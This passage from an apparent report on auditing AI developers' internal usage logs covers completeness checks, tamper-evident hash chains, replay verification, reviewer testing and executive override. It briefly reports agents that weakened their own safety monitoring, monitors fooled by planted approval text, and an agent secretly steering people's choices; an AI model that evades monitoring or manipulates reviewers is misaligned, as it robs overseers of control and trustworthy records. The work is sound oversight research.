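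The developer should also fix the criteria before the year begins and explain any later change. Even criteria it already meets would then have some value, because it couldn't quietly shorten its retention period or stop reviewing executives without violating the criteria. But the party that hires the auditor decides whether criteria suit its purposes, whoever wrote them. Even if the AICPA published a demanding set, a developer could choose an easier one that an auditor would accept, unless a law or a customer's contract required the AICPA's.

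## Testing whether the log is complete

Completeness is the hardest property of a usage log to test. A sample of the log can't reveal missing sessions, so the auditor needs a separate list of model use to compare with the log.

Financial auditors have the same problem with unrecorded debts. A company that wants to look healthier may leave debts out of its books, and studying the debts it did record won't reveal the others. PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US standard on sampling in financial audits, therefore tells auditors to sample from a source that would include the missing items. An auditor can look for unrecorded debts by checking payments the company made after the year ended. If it paid in January for goods that arrived in December, the debt should be in December's books. An auditor can look for unrecorded sales by starting with shipping documents.

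An auditor would start with some other trace of a model run and look for the matching entry in the usage log. Any coverage figure depends on a comparison like this. When OpenAI says its monitoring covers 99.9% of internal coding traffic, an auditor should first ask how it counted the total.

No standard says which traces of model use an auditor should rely on, so the five sources below are suggestions.

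| Source | What it captures | Who controls it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accelerator-hours**, from a job scheduler or cloud bill | Which account held which chips, and for how long | The developer's infrastructure team, or the cloud company for a bill | What anyone asked the model; extra sessions on a server that was running anyway |
| **Weight-loading records** | Which account or machine read a model's weights, and when | The team that runs the storage system | Everything that happens after the model loads |
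| **Network gateway records** | Which machines exchanged data, when, and how much | The network team, or a cloud company | Use that stays inside the cluster |
| **Identity and credential records** | Who logged in or got permission to reach a model | The IT security team, or an outside login provider | How many sessions followed, and what was in them |
| **The auditor's test sessions** | Whether a session the auditor already knows about reaches the log | The auditor | Access paths the auditor doesn't know about |

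The auditor would have to test these sources for completeness too. The best place to end this series of checks is with evidence from outside the company, such as a cloud provider's bill, or with something the auditor can count in person, such as the chips in a data center.

### Accelerator-hours

An accelerator is a specialized chip that runs AI models, and an accelerator-hour is one accelerator in use for one hour. Developers assign jobs to these chips with software called a scheduler, which records who used how many chips and for how long. If a developer rents its chips, the cloud company's bill is better evidence than the scheduler's records, because the cloud company has a financial incentive to charge for every hour.

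This check relies on a data center's fixed capacity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that a developer could prove it hadn't done a large training run by showing that its other, verified workloads add up to the full capacity. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a related check for cloud companies. Twice a year, a company would add up each customer's jobs, compare the total with the accelerator-hours it billed, and report the customer's computing use to the US government or an accredited auditor.

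Suppose Larkfield AI, the fictional developer from the earlier examples, has 100,000 accelerators. Over 90 days they provide 216 million accelerator-hours, which Larkfield accounts for like this:

| Use | Accelerator-hours |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 120,000,000 |
| Training and evaluation runs | 70,000,000 |
| Staff sessions and agents | 12,000,000 |
| Idle time, repairs and maintenance | 13,200,000 |
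| Unexplained | 800,000 |
| **Total** | **216,000,000** |

The unexplained hours are 0.37% of the total. If the auditor tolerates 0.5%, or 1.08 million accelerator-hours, Larkfield passes.

But one running copy of a model might need only eight accelerators, so running it for the whole 90 days would use 17,280 accelerator-hours, or 0.008% of the total. Larkfield's unexplained hours would be enough for 46 such copies, and the full tolerance for 62.

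A single copy of a model can generate a large amount of text. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) assume in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that each accelerator in a fully loaded cluster produces 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. At that rate, eight accelerators would produce about 124 billion tokens in 90 days.

A stricter tolerance wouldn't solve the problem. To notice one copy, the auditor would have to account for more than 99.99% of the hours, and ordinary breakdowns make that unrealistic. Using figures from Meta's training of Llama 3, Cankaya and colleagues estimate one unexpected hardware failure per 50,000 accelerator-hours. Larkfield would then have about 4,300 failures in the quarter. If each one put an eight-accelerator machine out of action for four hours, the lost time would total about 138,000 accelerator-hours, as much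 as eight copies would use running throughout the quarter. Modest errors in the repair records could easily exceed the hours used by one copy.

Hours are also a poor measure of work, because AI chips may run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of their theoretical speed (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*). Counting operations instead is difficult too, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example in which a developer declares 10^25 operations for a run that might actually have taken 1.5 × 10^25.

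Accelerator-hours are almost useless for detecting missing sessions from the chat tool and the internal API. Employees share servers that run all day, and a server uses the same number of hours whether it answers 10,000 requests or 10,003.

Compute totals are still worth checking because they can reveal large undeclared uses. If 1,000 accelerators did undeclared work all quarter, they would use 1% of Larkfield's hours, twice the tolerance. Baker and colleagues designed their proposals for activity on this scale, involving thousands of chips for months, and deliberately left out smaller activities. An executive's conversation with an unreleased model uses far too little compute to show up in the totals.

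### Tracing individual runs

Weight-loading records are more useful for detecting small-scale use because they list events instead of amounts. A machine has to copy a model's weights from storage into the accelerators' memory before the model can run, so a nine-hour session on eight accelerators leaves the same kind of entry as a month-long job on thousands.

The auditor could look for a usage record matching each load of an unreleased model during the year, or for the shorter kind of record that covers a training or evaluation run. This is the best available test for research clusters, where staff may use a model without going through the chat tool or API. The test works only if the developer keeps its weights in storage systems that record each read, so the auditor should first check the list of places where weights are stored. Different people should run those systems and the usage log.

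The main weakness is that a load doesn't show how much use followed. A researcher might load a model and ask it one question or 10,000. If the log contains one session for that load, the auditor can match the two without knowing whether other sessions are missing.

Network gateway records help fill this gap for some access paths. A gateway is a system that requests pass through on their way to a model, and it can count them. When an employee uses the chat tool from a laptop, the request has to cross the company's network, so the auditor can compare the gateway's count with the log's for every hour of the year. If the gateway handled 41,200 requests between 2 and 3 p.m. on a Tuesday and the log has 38,900, the auditor knows to examine that hour. Gateway records are much less useful on a cluster where the researcher's program and the model run on the same machine.

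Identity records help the auditor link model use to people. Suppose an engineer obtained credentials for an unreleased model on 40 days, but the log contains sessions on only 31 of them. The auditor can ask about the other nine days. The gap may be innocent, since people often log in and then don't use the model. The same comparison works well for executives and log administrators because there are few enough of them to check everyone.

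### Test sessions

An auditor can also create sessions and then look for them in the log. For example, the auditor might ask a model through each access path to summarize a particular document, note the exact time and wording, and request the records from the developer a month later. This tests accuracy as well as completeness, because the auditor knows what each entry should contain.

A stronger claim by the developer requires more test sessions. If a path fails to log a fraction *p* of its sessions, the chance that *n* random test sessions all reach the log is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 59 test sessions all appear, the auditor can be 95% confident that the path logs at least 95% of such sessions. AS 2315 suggests that a failure rate of 5% or possibly less could be tolerable when an auditor relies heavily on a sample as evidence that a control works.

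That is far too lenient for the illustrative completeness criterion, which requires 99.9%. To establish that rate with the same confidence, the auditor would need to run about 3,000 test sessions on each path and find every one in the log. A script could run these in an afternoon, but they would only show that logging worked that afternoon. Spreading them across the year would be better, and the staff who run the log shouldn't know which sessions are tests.

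The results only apply to sessions similar to the tests, so the auditor should use several kinds of account, including an executive's account used with the executive's permission, and several kinds of task, including agents that start other agents. Test sessions can't reveal a path that nobody has told the auditor about, so the auditor needs the other sources to find one.

### Combining the sources

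Suppose a Larkfield researcher runs an unreleased model on eight accelerators for nine hours on a Saturday, and the session is missing from the log. It uses 72 accelerator-hours, about 0.00003% of the quarter's total, which is too little to notice in the compute figures. But the storage system shows that the model was loaded, the scheduler shows a job that began at the same time, and the login system has the researcher's name. With these three records, the auditor can identify the missing session and the person to ask about it.

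A computer can compare every load with the log, so the auditor doesn't have to sample. Suppose it finds a match for 49,700 of the quarter's 50,000 loads. Of the remaining 300, the developer says 210 were jobs that crashed before the model answered anything and 75 were backup copies. The auditor could check a sample of those explanations against error messages and backup schedules, but should investigate all 15 loads that have no explanation. Under AS 2315, auditors should similarly examine items individually when the risk of relying on a sample isn't justified.

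The auditor can also use two lists to help estimate how much both lists missed. Ecologists do something similar to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch, mark and release some fish, then check how many of the next catch have marks.

Suppose the storage records for one cluster contain 10,000 runs, the usage log contains 9,000, and 8,900 are in both. The log includes 89% of the runs in the storage records, so its 9,000 entries are probably about 89% of all runs, which gives a total of about 10,112. The two lists together contain 10,100 different runs, so about 12 are probably missing from both.

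This estimate assumes that the two lists miss runs for unrelated reasons. If one power failure can stop both systems from recording, or one administrator can change both lists, the true number could be much higher than the estimate. The method is therefore suitable for estimating accidental gaps but not deliberate ones. The risk of shared failures or tampering is also a good reason to have separate teams run the systems.

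The developer must keep all of these sources, as well as the usage log, for the whole period of the audit.

### Checking entries by replaying them

A log with the right number of entries could still be incomplete if some entries were false. Researchers have developed a way to check whether a particular model produced the output in a record.

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random. The randomness comes from a starting number called a seed, so the same model with the same input and seed should produce almost the same output. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on this. The verifier runs the recorded input and output through a trusted copy of the model, then scores how far each recorded token is from the one the seed should have produced. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens match exactly, and the rest differ because of tiny rounding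 errors that vary between machines.

The researchers tried this on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters. With 300 tokens, about a page of text, the test almost perfectly distinguished a model from a version of it compressed to use 4-bit numbers, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing). It was less reliable at detecting smaller changes to the 30-billion-parameter model, such as a slightly higher randomness setting, when honest outputs came from a mixture of hardware. Replaying a session takes less computing than generating it did, because the verifier can process the whole output at once.

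An auditor could replay a few hundred entries to check that each records the correct model version. The developer would have to store the seed, which the illustrative criteria don't require, and keep old versions of its models. Karvonen and colleagues have released their code for vLLM, a common program for running models, but a frontier developer would probably have to adapt it to its own software.

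Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, put the replay on a separate server, isolated from the machines that answer users. They wanted to detect thieves hiding a model's weights in its answers, but an auditor could use the same arrangement. For a 30-billion-parameter model, their method limited hidden information to less than 0.5% of what the answers could otherwise carry. The paper gives the false-alarm rate as below 1% in its abstract and 0.01% in the main text. Over a million checks, the first rate could mean up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100, so an auditor would need to measure the rate on the developer's own systems.

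Replay is the closest of these research methods to practical use in an audit, but it still only tests entries that exist.

### Checking a data center from outside

Other researchers are studying the harder problem of how one country could verify what a rival's data centers are doing without trusting the rival's records. An auditor can interview staff and inspect systems, but has to detect much smaller workloads. Most of this research is about detecting large training runs, while most staff sessions are inference, which means using an already trained model.

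**Network traffic.** Cankaya and colleagues propose putting a device on every data cable between a cluster and the outside world. The device would compute hashes, which are short digital fingerprints, of all the data that passed through and send only the hashes to the verifier. The verifier could later pick hashes at random and ask for the original data, which would have to match. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

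This would be useful for requests that staff send to a cluster from their laptops, but it wouldn't directly record work that stayed inside the cluster. The device doesn't exist yet. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits. They point to existing systems that run at comparable speeds, and expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

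A chip's readings about itself pass through software the operator controls, so *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) uses a current probe that belongs to the verifier. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 accelerator and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A detection program learned what the declared work looked like, then flagged anything different.

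The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, including training that Kimpson tried to disguise. It wrongly flagged 0.6% of the periods in which the model was generating text as declared. When it ran as a continuous monitor, it caught all 188 hidden episodes of training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

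These results are excellent, but they come from one chip and a very small model, and they depend on an accurate recording of the declared work. If that recording is wrong, the monitor may miss training without showing any sign of a fault, so an auditor would have to supervise the recording closely. More importantly for usage records, Kimpson tested only whether the monitor could detect training, and an unlogged conversation with a model would probably draw much the same current as a logged one.

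The earlier *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used the chips' own readings instead of a probe. Kimpson reports that the method identified training with 98% accuracy across nine types of chip, but did much worse against some attempts to disguise the training.

A power meter for a whole data center would be easier to install than a probe on every chip. Large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this pattern as its speed drifts. The program was tested only on simulated data, where it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. Staff conversations with a model don't produce such a regular pattern.

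Total electricity use is also not a good measure of how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models energy use as the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, plus an overhead. The meter measures only the total. On an Nvidia A100, the energy per operation varied by a factor of about 25, depending on the type of calculation and the numbers in it, so very different amounts of work can use the same amount of electricity.

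Even when the verifier knows which number format the declared work used, meter readings could be consistent with undeclared work equal to at least 41% of the machine's capacity. The upper limit is 116%, which exceeds full capacity because some calculations run faster than the declared kind. It falls to 5.9% under a long list of extra conditions, some of which nobody can meet today. The researchers don't extend their result to a whole data center. If 5.9% did apply to Larkfield's fleet, that would be 5,900 accelerators, whereas the auditor in the earlier example needed to find eight.

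Baker and colleagues concluded in 2025 that operators could probably evade technical verification methods until researchers made substantial progress. Later work has made detecting training look much more feasible but has done little to help an auditor find small amounts of unlogged inference. For now, the developer's own storage, network and login records are more useful for this purpose.

### Which claims could support an opinion today

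Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, so an auditor doesn't have to rule out every possible gap in the log. Still, the evidence is much better for some claims than for others.

| Claim | Could an auditor give reasonable assurance today? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The log includes at least 99.9% of requests through the chat tool and internal API. | Probably, if all requests pass through a gateway | Gateway counts and test sessions |
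| Every load of a listed model's weights from controlled storage has a matching record and a named person. | Probably, if separate teams run the storage system and the log | Storage, scheduler and login records |
| The developer can explain at least 99.5% of its accelerator-hours. | Yes, but this only rules out large undeclared uses | A count of the chips, scheduler records and cloud bills |
| The log includes every question that staff put to models on research clusters. | Only where staff have to use software that creates the records automatically | Tests of that restriction, weight-loading records and test sessions |
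| Nobody used any model without leaving a record. | No | No combination of sources could establish this |

These are judgments about an engagement nobody seems to have tried. They assume that the developer cooperates and that its staff haven't conspired to falsify several systems at once. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, judge that the levels of assurance needed to rule out serious deception by a developer aren't yet feasible.

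The developer should write its assertion to fit the evidence. Larkfield might say:

> In each month of 2027, Larkfield's log contained a usage record for at least 99.9% of requests made through its chat tool and internal API. Whenever anyone loaded a listed model's weights from controlled storage, Larkfield recorded who did so and why. Larkfield does not assert that the log contains every question staff asked a model after loading it onto a research cluster.

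The last sentence would disappoint outsiders who worry about insider misuse, but it is better than a broad claim that the auditor can't test. Larkfield could make a stronger claim the following year by requiring staff to run research models through software that writes a usage record for every request. Researchers would lose some flexibility, so Larkfield could start with its most capable unreleased models and those without safeguards.

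## Testing retention, alteration and review, including for executives

A complete log is of little use if the company deletes it too soon, someone can rewrite it, or nobody reads it. An auditor can test for most of these problems more easily than for missing entries, but will find it harder to judge whether reviewers review the log well and whether the controls would work against the company's executives.

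### Retention

The auditor can begin with the deletion settings. Larkfield AI, the fictional developer, probably keeps its records in several systems, such as the main log, a search tool and an archive, each with its own setting. The auditor should also read the history of changes to those settings, because a system set to keep records for two years in December may have been set to keep them for 30 days in June.

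Settings only show what should happen, so the auditor should also ask for old records. The auditor's own test sessions from the previous year are ideal. For other people's sessions, the auditor could pick 40 weight-loading entries from 20 months ago and ask for the matching transcripts. Larkfield should produce readable transcripts within a few days, and any that can't be decrypted because the key is lost should not count as produced.

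The auditor should ask for each old record from both the company's everyday log and its protected copy, and compare the two. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires securities brokers to keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or in a system that tracks every change. When the SEC revised this rule, it noted in the Federal Register (2022) that firms generally retrieved records from their everyday business systems because the protected copies were harder to use, and AI developers would probably do the same.

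Backups need a separate test. The auditor could pick a day, watch staff restore that day's records to an empty system, and compare them with the originals. The law firm Davis Polk explains that brokers must either hold backups to the same technical standard as the main records or have equally good redundancy. Usage records need a similar rule, because an insider who couldn't edit the main log might edit the backup and then make the main log fail.

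Brokers' systems must also verify automatically that their records are complete, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). To test a similar check at Larkfield, the auditor could remove a few test records from a batch on its way to the archive and see whether the system raises an error.

A legal hold is an instruction to stop deleting certain records because of a lawsuit or investigation. In a sample audit report, Gomez and colleagues describe a failure to do this, in which a company's normal retention schedule deleted conversation data before anyone could investigate an incident. The auditor should start from the company's incidents, complaints and lawsuits, because a list of holds won't show cases where nobody issued one. The auditor could also ask for a hold on a few test sessions that are about to expire, then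 check a month later that their records still exist.

If Larkfield can't produce two of the 40 transcripts, the auditor can't test them and should ordinarily count them as failures under the PCAOB's sampling standard. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) treats a lost log as a record-keeping failure that leaves open whether anyone broke the underlying rule. The two approaches are compatible here, since Larkfield has failed to retain two records but the auditor has no evidence that the users did anything wrong.

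### Alteration

Write-once storage lets a system add a record but not change or delete it before a set date. The auditor can test this by watching an administrator try to edit a test record. The auditor should also find out who can switch off the protection and whether the owner of the cloud account could delete the whole store.

Some privacy laws require companies to delete personal data, which is a problem if the storage doesn't allow deletion. One workaround is to encrypt each record with its own key and destroy the key when the data must be deleted, although it isn't clear that this satisfies every privacy law. Anyone who can destroy the keys can in effect delete the records, so the auditor should test control of the keys too.

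Agents need the same restrictions as people. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents weakened its safety monitoring after interpreting routine coding instructions as permission. The auditor should therefore repeat the editing test from an agent's account.

A hash chain makes changes easier to detect. Changing even one letter of an entry changes its hash, or digital fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it. Here is a chain of three entries, with invented hashes that are much shorter than real ones:

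| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 09:10, engineer: fix a bug | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Monday 21:40, executive: find a journalist's home address | 7c1e | b290 |
| 3 | Tuesday 08:05, researcher: summarize a paper | b290 | 4fd8 |

If someone changes entry 2 to "executive: plan a vacation", its hash becomes e613. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, b290, so checking the chain would show a mismatch. The auditor would know that someone had tampered with the log, but not who did it or what the entry originally said.

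The chain alone wouldn't reveal any of these:

- An administrator changes entry 2, puts e613 into entry 3, and recalculates entry 3's hash. The chain is consistent again.
- Someone deletes entry 3. The first two entries still form a valid chain.
- The executive's session never reaches the log, or reaches it under someone else's name.

An outside party can solve the first two problems by keeping the latest hash and the number of entries. If the auditor received "3 entries, 4fd8" on Tuesday morning, neither the rewritten log nor the shortened one would match. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a log for AI systems used in genome design, recommends keeping both the hash and the count. The auditor learns nothing about the sessions from either, so Larkfield could send both every hour.

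The company can't fill this role itself. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when a company runs its own append-only log, which accepts additions but no changes, readers still have to trust the company.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested these methods by tampering with a 10,000-entry log of simulated agent activity. A hash chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions tested. It missed changes to the last entry because there was no later entry to expose them. It also never detected a fork, in which someone keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people. Sealing the entries in batches fixed the problem with the last entry, and publishing a hash of each batch on a blockchain exposed every fork.

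The full system typically added only about 48 millionths of a second per entry, so speed isn't a good reason to leave it out. Bindschaedler and colleagues think a blockchain is most useful when the parties haven't agreed in advance on someone to trust. Larkfield probably doesn't need one, because it and its readers could agree to trust the auditor or a timestamping service.

The auditor should check that the hashes arrived on schedule, because a gap would give someone time to rewrite recent entries. A hash held outside the company can't restore a record the company has destroyed, so an outside party should hold a full encrypted copy of the most sensitive records, such as those of executives' sessions.

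Entries can also be missing or false from the start. Zhao describes an experiment in which a hash chain over an agent program's own log detected none of 28 such omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the program detected all 28. *Hearsay* (2026) explains that the outside log records every request to the model and every reply, and that a program then checks each log against the other.

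### Whether the review took place

Under the illustrative criteria, a reviewer outside the user's reporting line reads at least 400 randomly selected sessions a month, or 4,800 a year. The auditor should sample across the whole year from the list of sessions that were due for review, because a list of completed reviews leaves out any that were missed.

For each session, the auditor checks who reviewed it, when, and what they concluded. The criteria also require an entry whenever someone opens a transcript, which helps show whether the reviewer read it. For example, a reviewer who closed 60 long sessions in four minutes probably didn't read them.

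The sample size depends on how low a failure rate the auditor wants to support. As with the test sessions, if 59 random sessions contain no exceptions, the auditor can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% (0.95^59 ≈ 0.048). Supporting a rate below 1% takes 299 sessions without an exception. In either case, a single exception considerably increases the number of sessions needed.

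| Exceptions found | Sessions needed to support a rate below 5% | Sessions needed to support a rate below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 |

The auditor should choose the sample size and the acceptable number of exceptions in advance, because adding sessions until the result looks good justifies less confidence than the table shows.

The cause of an exception matters as well as the number of exceptions. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should consider whether a failure was careless or deliberate, and a deliberate one ordinarily calls for a broader response. If one of 299 review files turned out to be backdated, it would be a mistake to report a 0.3% error rate and do nothing more.

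### Why random samples miss rare misuse

A sample of 299 sessions can show that reviewers usually do their job, but it is almost useless for finding rare misuse. If 10 of a million sessions involve misuse, a random sample of 299 has about a 0.3% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance of including at least one, the auditor would need to read about 259,000 sessions.

The auditor therefore has to look where misuse is more likely. Suppose eight of the 10 bad sessions are among 2,000 that took place outside working hours and used a model without safeguards. A random sample of 299 from that group has a 73% chance of including at least one of them. Reading all 2,000 would find all eight, provided the auditor recognized them.

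Other groups worth selecting include sessions exempt from logging or review, those run by log administrators, and those run by people who have just resigned. The auditor should change some of the groups every year so that insiders can't learn which sessions to avoid.

Risk-based selection depends on the auditor guessing correctly where the risks are, and the results don't apply to sessions outside the chosen groups. The auditor still needs a random sample to draw conclusions about the whole log.

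### Whether the reviewers are any good

A review file shows that someone reached a conclusion, but the conclusion may be wrong. Zhao similarly argues that even a perfect record of a person approving an agent's action doesn't show what the person understood.

One test is **reperformance**, in which the auditor's own specialists read the same sessions without seeing the reviewers' conclusions, then compare results. But misuse is so rare that a reviewer who marked every session as harmless would agree with the specialists nearly every time.

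*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes the same problem with an AI scanner that looks for violations in transcripts. The researchers sampled flagged and unflagged transcripts separately, aiming for 25 of each per benchmark, but struggled to find 100 confirmed violations. Their estimates of how many violations the scanner caught were therefore imprecise. An auditor should also sample flagged and unflagged records separately, and expect similar imprecision.

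**Seeded cases** let an auditor test reviewers when real misuse is scarce. The auditor plants sessions containing known misuse among the real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes this kind of test for AI developers and cites two precedents. US airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories must analyze samples whose results only the tester knows. Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of the human reviewers at an AI company.

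If the reviewers catch all 59 randomly chosen seeded cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 5% of cases like those. The cases therefore need to be realistic and varied. Some should consist of several sessions that look harmless separately and reveal a plan only when read together. The auditor should keep a sealed list of the cases so that nobody faces a false accusation.

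Seeded tests probably make reviewers look better than they are, because people are more careful when they suspect a test. But the tests may also improve real reviews if reviewers know that any session might be a test and read all of them more carefully.

The auditor can also ask reviewers to explain their decisions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that AI researchers explain their work to independent auditors without help from AI, as students do when defending a thesis. An auditor could pick five sessions that a reviewer had closed and ask what the agent did in each and why it was acceptable. This would quickly show whether the reviewer had understood the transcripts.

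Finally, the auditor should trace alerts until they are resolved. In an OpenAI incident described by Pistillo and colleagues, a monitor flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another 2.5 hours to stop the run. An auditor who measured only how quickly someone looked at the alert would have missed that delay.

For insider misuse, the last step might be reporting to the board instead of stopping a run. The auditor should examine every serious alert and a sample of minor ones, including alerts that someone downgraded.

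### When a model does the first review

At a large developer, people can't read everything that looks suspicious. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and that people read about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarized the rest. They estimate from Anthropic's figures that its most-used internal platform produces 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People therefore read at most about one in a million.

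The illustrative review criterion requires a person to read every session with a warning sign. If Larkfield had 100,000 such sessions a week and each took 10 minutes to read, it would need more than 400 full-time reviewers. Larkfield would have to let a model do the first review, and the criterion would have to state which sessions the model could close without a person reading them. The auditor would then test the model as part of the control.

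Seeded cases should enter at the beginning of the process. Suppose the auditor plants 100 cases. The monitor flags 90 of them, an AI filter passes 60 of those to human reviewers, and the reviewers recognize 54. The reviewers have caught 90% of the cases they saw, but the whole process has caught only 54% of those planted.

The auditor should also sample the sessions that the model closed. If the auditor reads 299 of the week's roughly 99,950 unread transcripts and finds nothing serious, it can conclude that fewer than 1% of the unread transcripts contain anything serious, but that could still be almost 1,000 transcripts.

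An AI reviewer raises some questions that a human one doesn't:

- **Has the model changed?** If Larkfield replaced it in July, tests from March show little about the second half of the year. A new instruction or threshold could have as much effect as a new model, so the auditor needs the history of those changes and the names of the people who can make them.
- **Does it share blind spots with the models it reviews?** A monitor based on the same model as an agent might make the same mistakes. The auditor could have a different company's model review a sample.
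- **Can a user or agent influence it?** Some seeded cases should contain text addressed to the reviewing model, such as a claim that the security team has already approved the session.
- **What do people see?** If they read only the model's summary, they may miss whatever it left out.

The auditor's specialists should work from full transcripts, even where the company's reviewers use summaries, because the evidence on summaries is not encouraging. Anthropic acknowledged that it hadn't extensively evaluated its summarization and human review steps. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent was secretly promoting.

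### Executives

Accountants call it **management override** when senior people get around controls that work on everyone else. A chief executive could demand an exemption from logging, tell an administrator to change a setting, or have an assistant run a session. None of these requires technical skill, so the auditor has to examine executives' authority as well as the software.

The auditor can start with the log administrators. Under the PCAOB standard, sampling generally doesn't suit controls that depend on separation of duties, so the auditor should instead list everyone who can change the log, its settings or the review queue, and find out who decides their pay and who can dismiss them. If an administrator who reports to the chief executive can erase the chief executive's records without anyone else's approval, the control is badly designed, even if nobody has erased anything.

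The auditor should also interview administrators privately and ask whether anyone has told them to change, delete or skip a record. An administrator who would never volunteer this information may still answer a direct question from an outsider.

Executives are few enough that the auditor can often test all their records. If Larkfield has 20 executives who each run 2,000 sessions a year, the auditor can use a computer to check all 40,000 sessions for early deletion, exemptions and differences between the two copies. The illustrative criteria require a review of at least 25 sessions per executive per quarter, so the auditor could also check all 2,000 review files. The auditor should report every missing review, because if some were tolerated, one of them could be for the session an executive wanted to hide.

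Reviewing 25 random sessions per quarter isn't enough on its own, because if an executive runs 500 sessions, any particular one has a 95% chance of not being reviewed. The reviewer should also read every executive session that involves an unreleased model or one without safeguards. There should be few enough of these for a person to read.

If an executive has few or no sessions at a company where nearly everyone uses models all day, a human assistant may be running sessions for them. The auditor could compare the assistant's sessions with the executive's calendar and documents, and ask the assistant who requested the work. Shared accounts are harder to investigate because their records don't show who used them. The criteria forbid shared accounts, and the auditor can look for them by checking whether any account was active in two places at once.

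Reviews of executives should go to a committee of independent directors. The auditor should compare the reviewer's original findings with what the committee received, and read the minutes to see how the committee responded. Gomez and colleagues suggest testing an AI safety framework by looking for a time when it stopped or changed a decision. Here, the auditor would look for a time when a reviewer questioned an executive's session and the committee pursued it.

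But good minutes aren't sufficient evidence. Gomez and colleagues point out that the credit agency Equifax had documented risk registers and incident procedures but failed to patch known vulnerabilities before its 2017 data breach.

There may be no real case to examine, either because the executives behaved well or because nobody dared to question them. With the committee's approval, the auditor could find out by planting a suspicious session under an executive's name without telling the executive or the reviewers. The test would show whether the case reached the committee, and perhaps whether someone warned the executive first.

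### If leaders can dismiss the reviewers

A skeptic might say that none of this works if the chief executive can dismiss the reviewer. The chief executive may not need to, because a reviewer whose job and company shares are at risk can guess which findings would be unwelcome. A founder who controls most of the votes could also replace the independent directors. A clean record is weak evidence that the control works, since an executive with nothing to hide has no reason to override it.

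Larkfield could make dismissal harder by giving the reviewer a fixed term and requiring the committee to approve any change in the reviewer's pay or employment. It could also agree to tell the auditor within five days of a reviewer or log administrator leaving, so that the auditor can interview them. If the chief executive could still dismiss the reviewer without anyone else's approval, the auditor should treat this as a flaw in the control's design, even if the reviewer had worked well that year.

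These measures would help at a company whose board can stand up to its chief executive. They wouldn't stop a founder who can replace the board, and the skeptic is right that internal review is unreliable at such a company. But dismissing a reviewer doesn't change the hashes and encrypted copies that outsiders already hold. A court or a later board could still use them to find out what the founder did before the dismissal, as long as the founder doesn't control the only keys. The founder might then be able to stop the logging too, but the outside party would notice when the hourly hashes stopped arriving.

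## Who could do the work: independence, skill and access

Few organizations could credibly examine a developer's usage records. The largest accounting firms know how to run an examination, but some also sell or use the developers' models. AI safety groups know the models better but don't have to follow accountants' independence rules.

### What the independence rules require

Under the AICPA's Code of Professional Conduct, an accountant who examines usage records must be independent of the developer. The accountant must also appear independent, so even an honest one fails the requirement if an informed outsider would reasonably doubt that honesty. Some ties disqualify the accountant, while others are allowed with safeguards, such as a second review by a partner who has no stake in the relationship.

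The AICPA's ethics committee wrote most of its independence guidance with financial audits in mind, although the guidance applies to all attestation work. Mullins, in *PEEC releases clarifying guidance on independence in SSAE engagements*, describes revisions that add examples for other subjects without changing how the rules are meant to apply. The revisions cover engagements that begin on or after June 15, 2026. Their main addition is a defined term, "period covered by the attest report", which replaces a phrase about financial statements. NASBA, the association of the state boards that license accountants, says in its *Professional Standards Spotlight* (2026) that this period can differ between types of engagement. It calls the revisions the first phase of a longer project.

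The new term matters for usage records because the auditor may be hired late in the year. Suppose a developer hires a firm in October 2027 to examine its controls for the whole of 2027. If the firm ran the developer's log reviews in February and stopped long before October, it would still be examining its own work.

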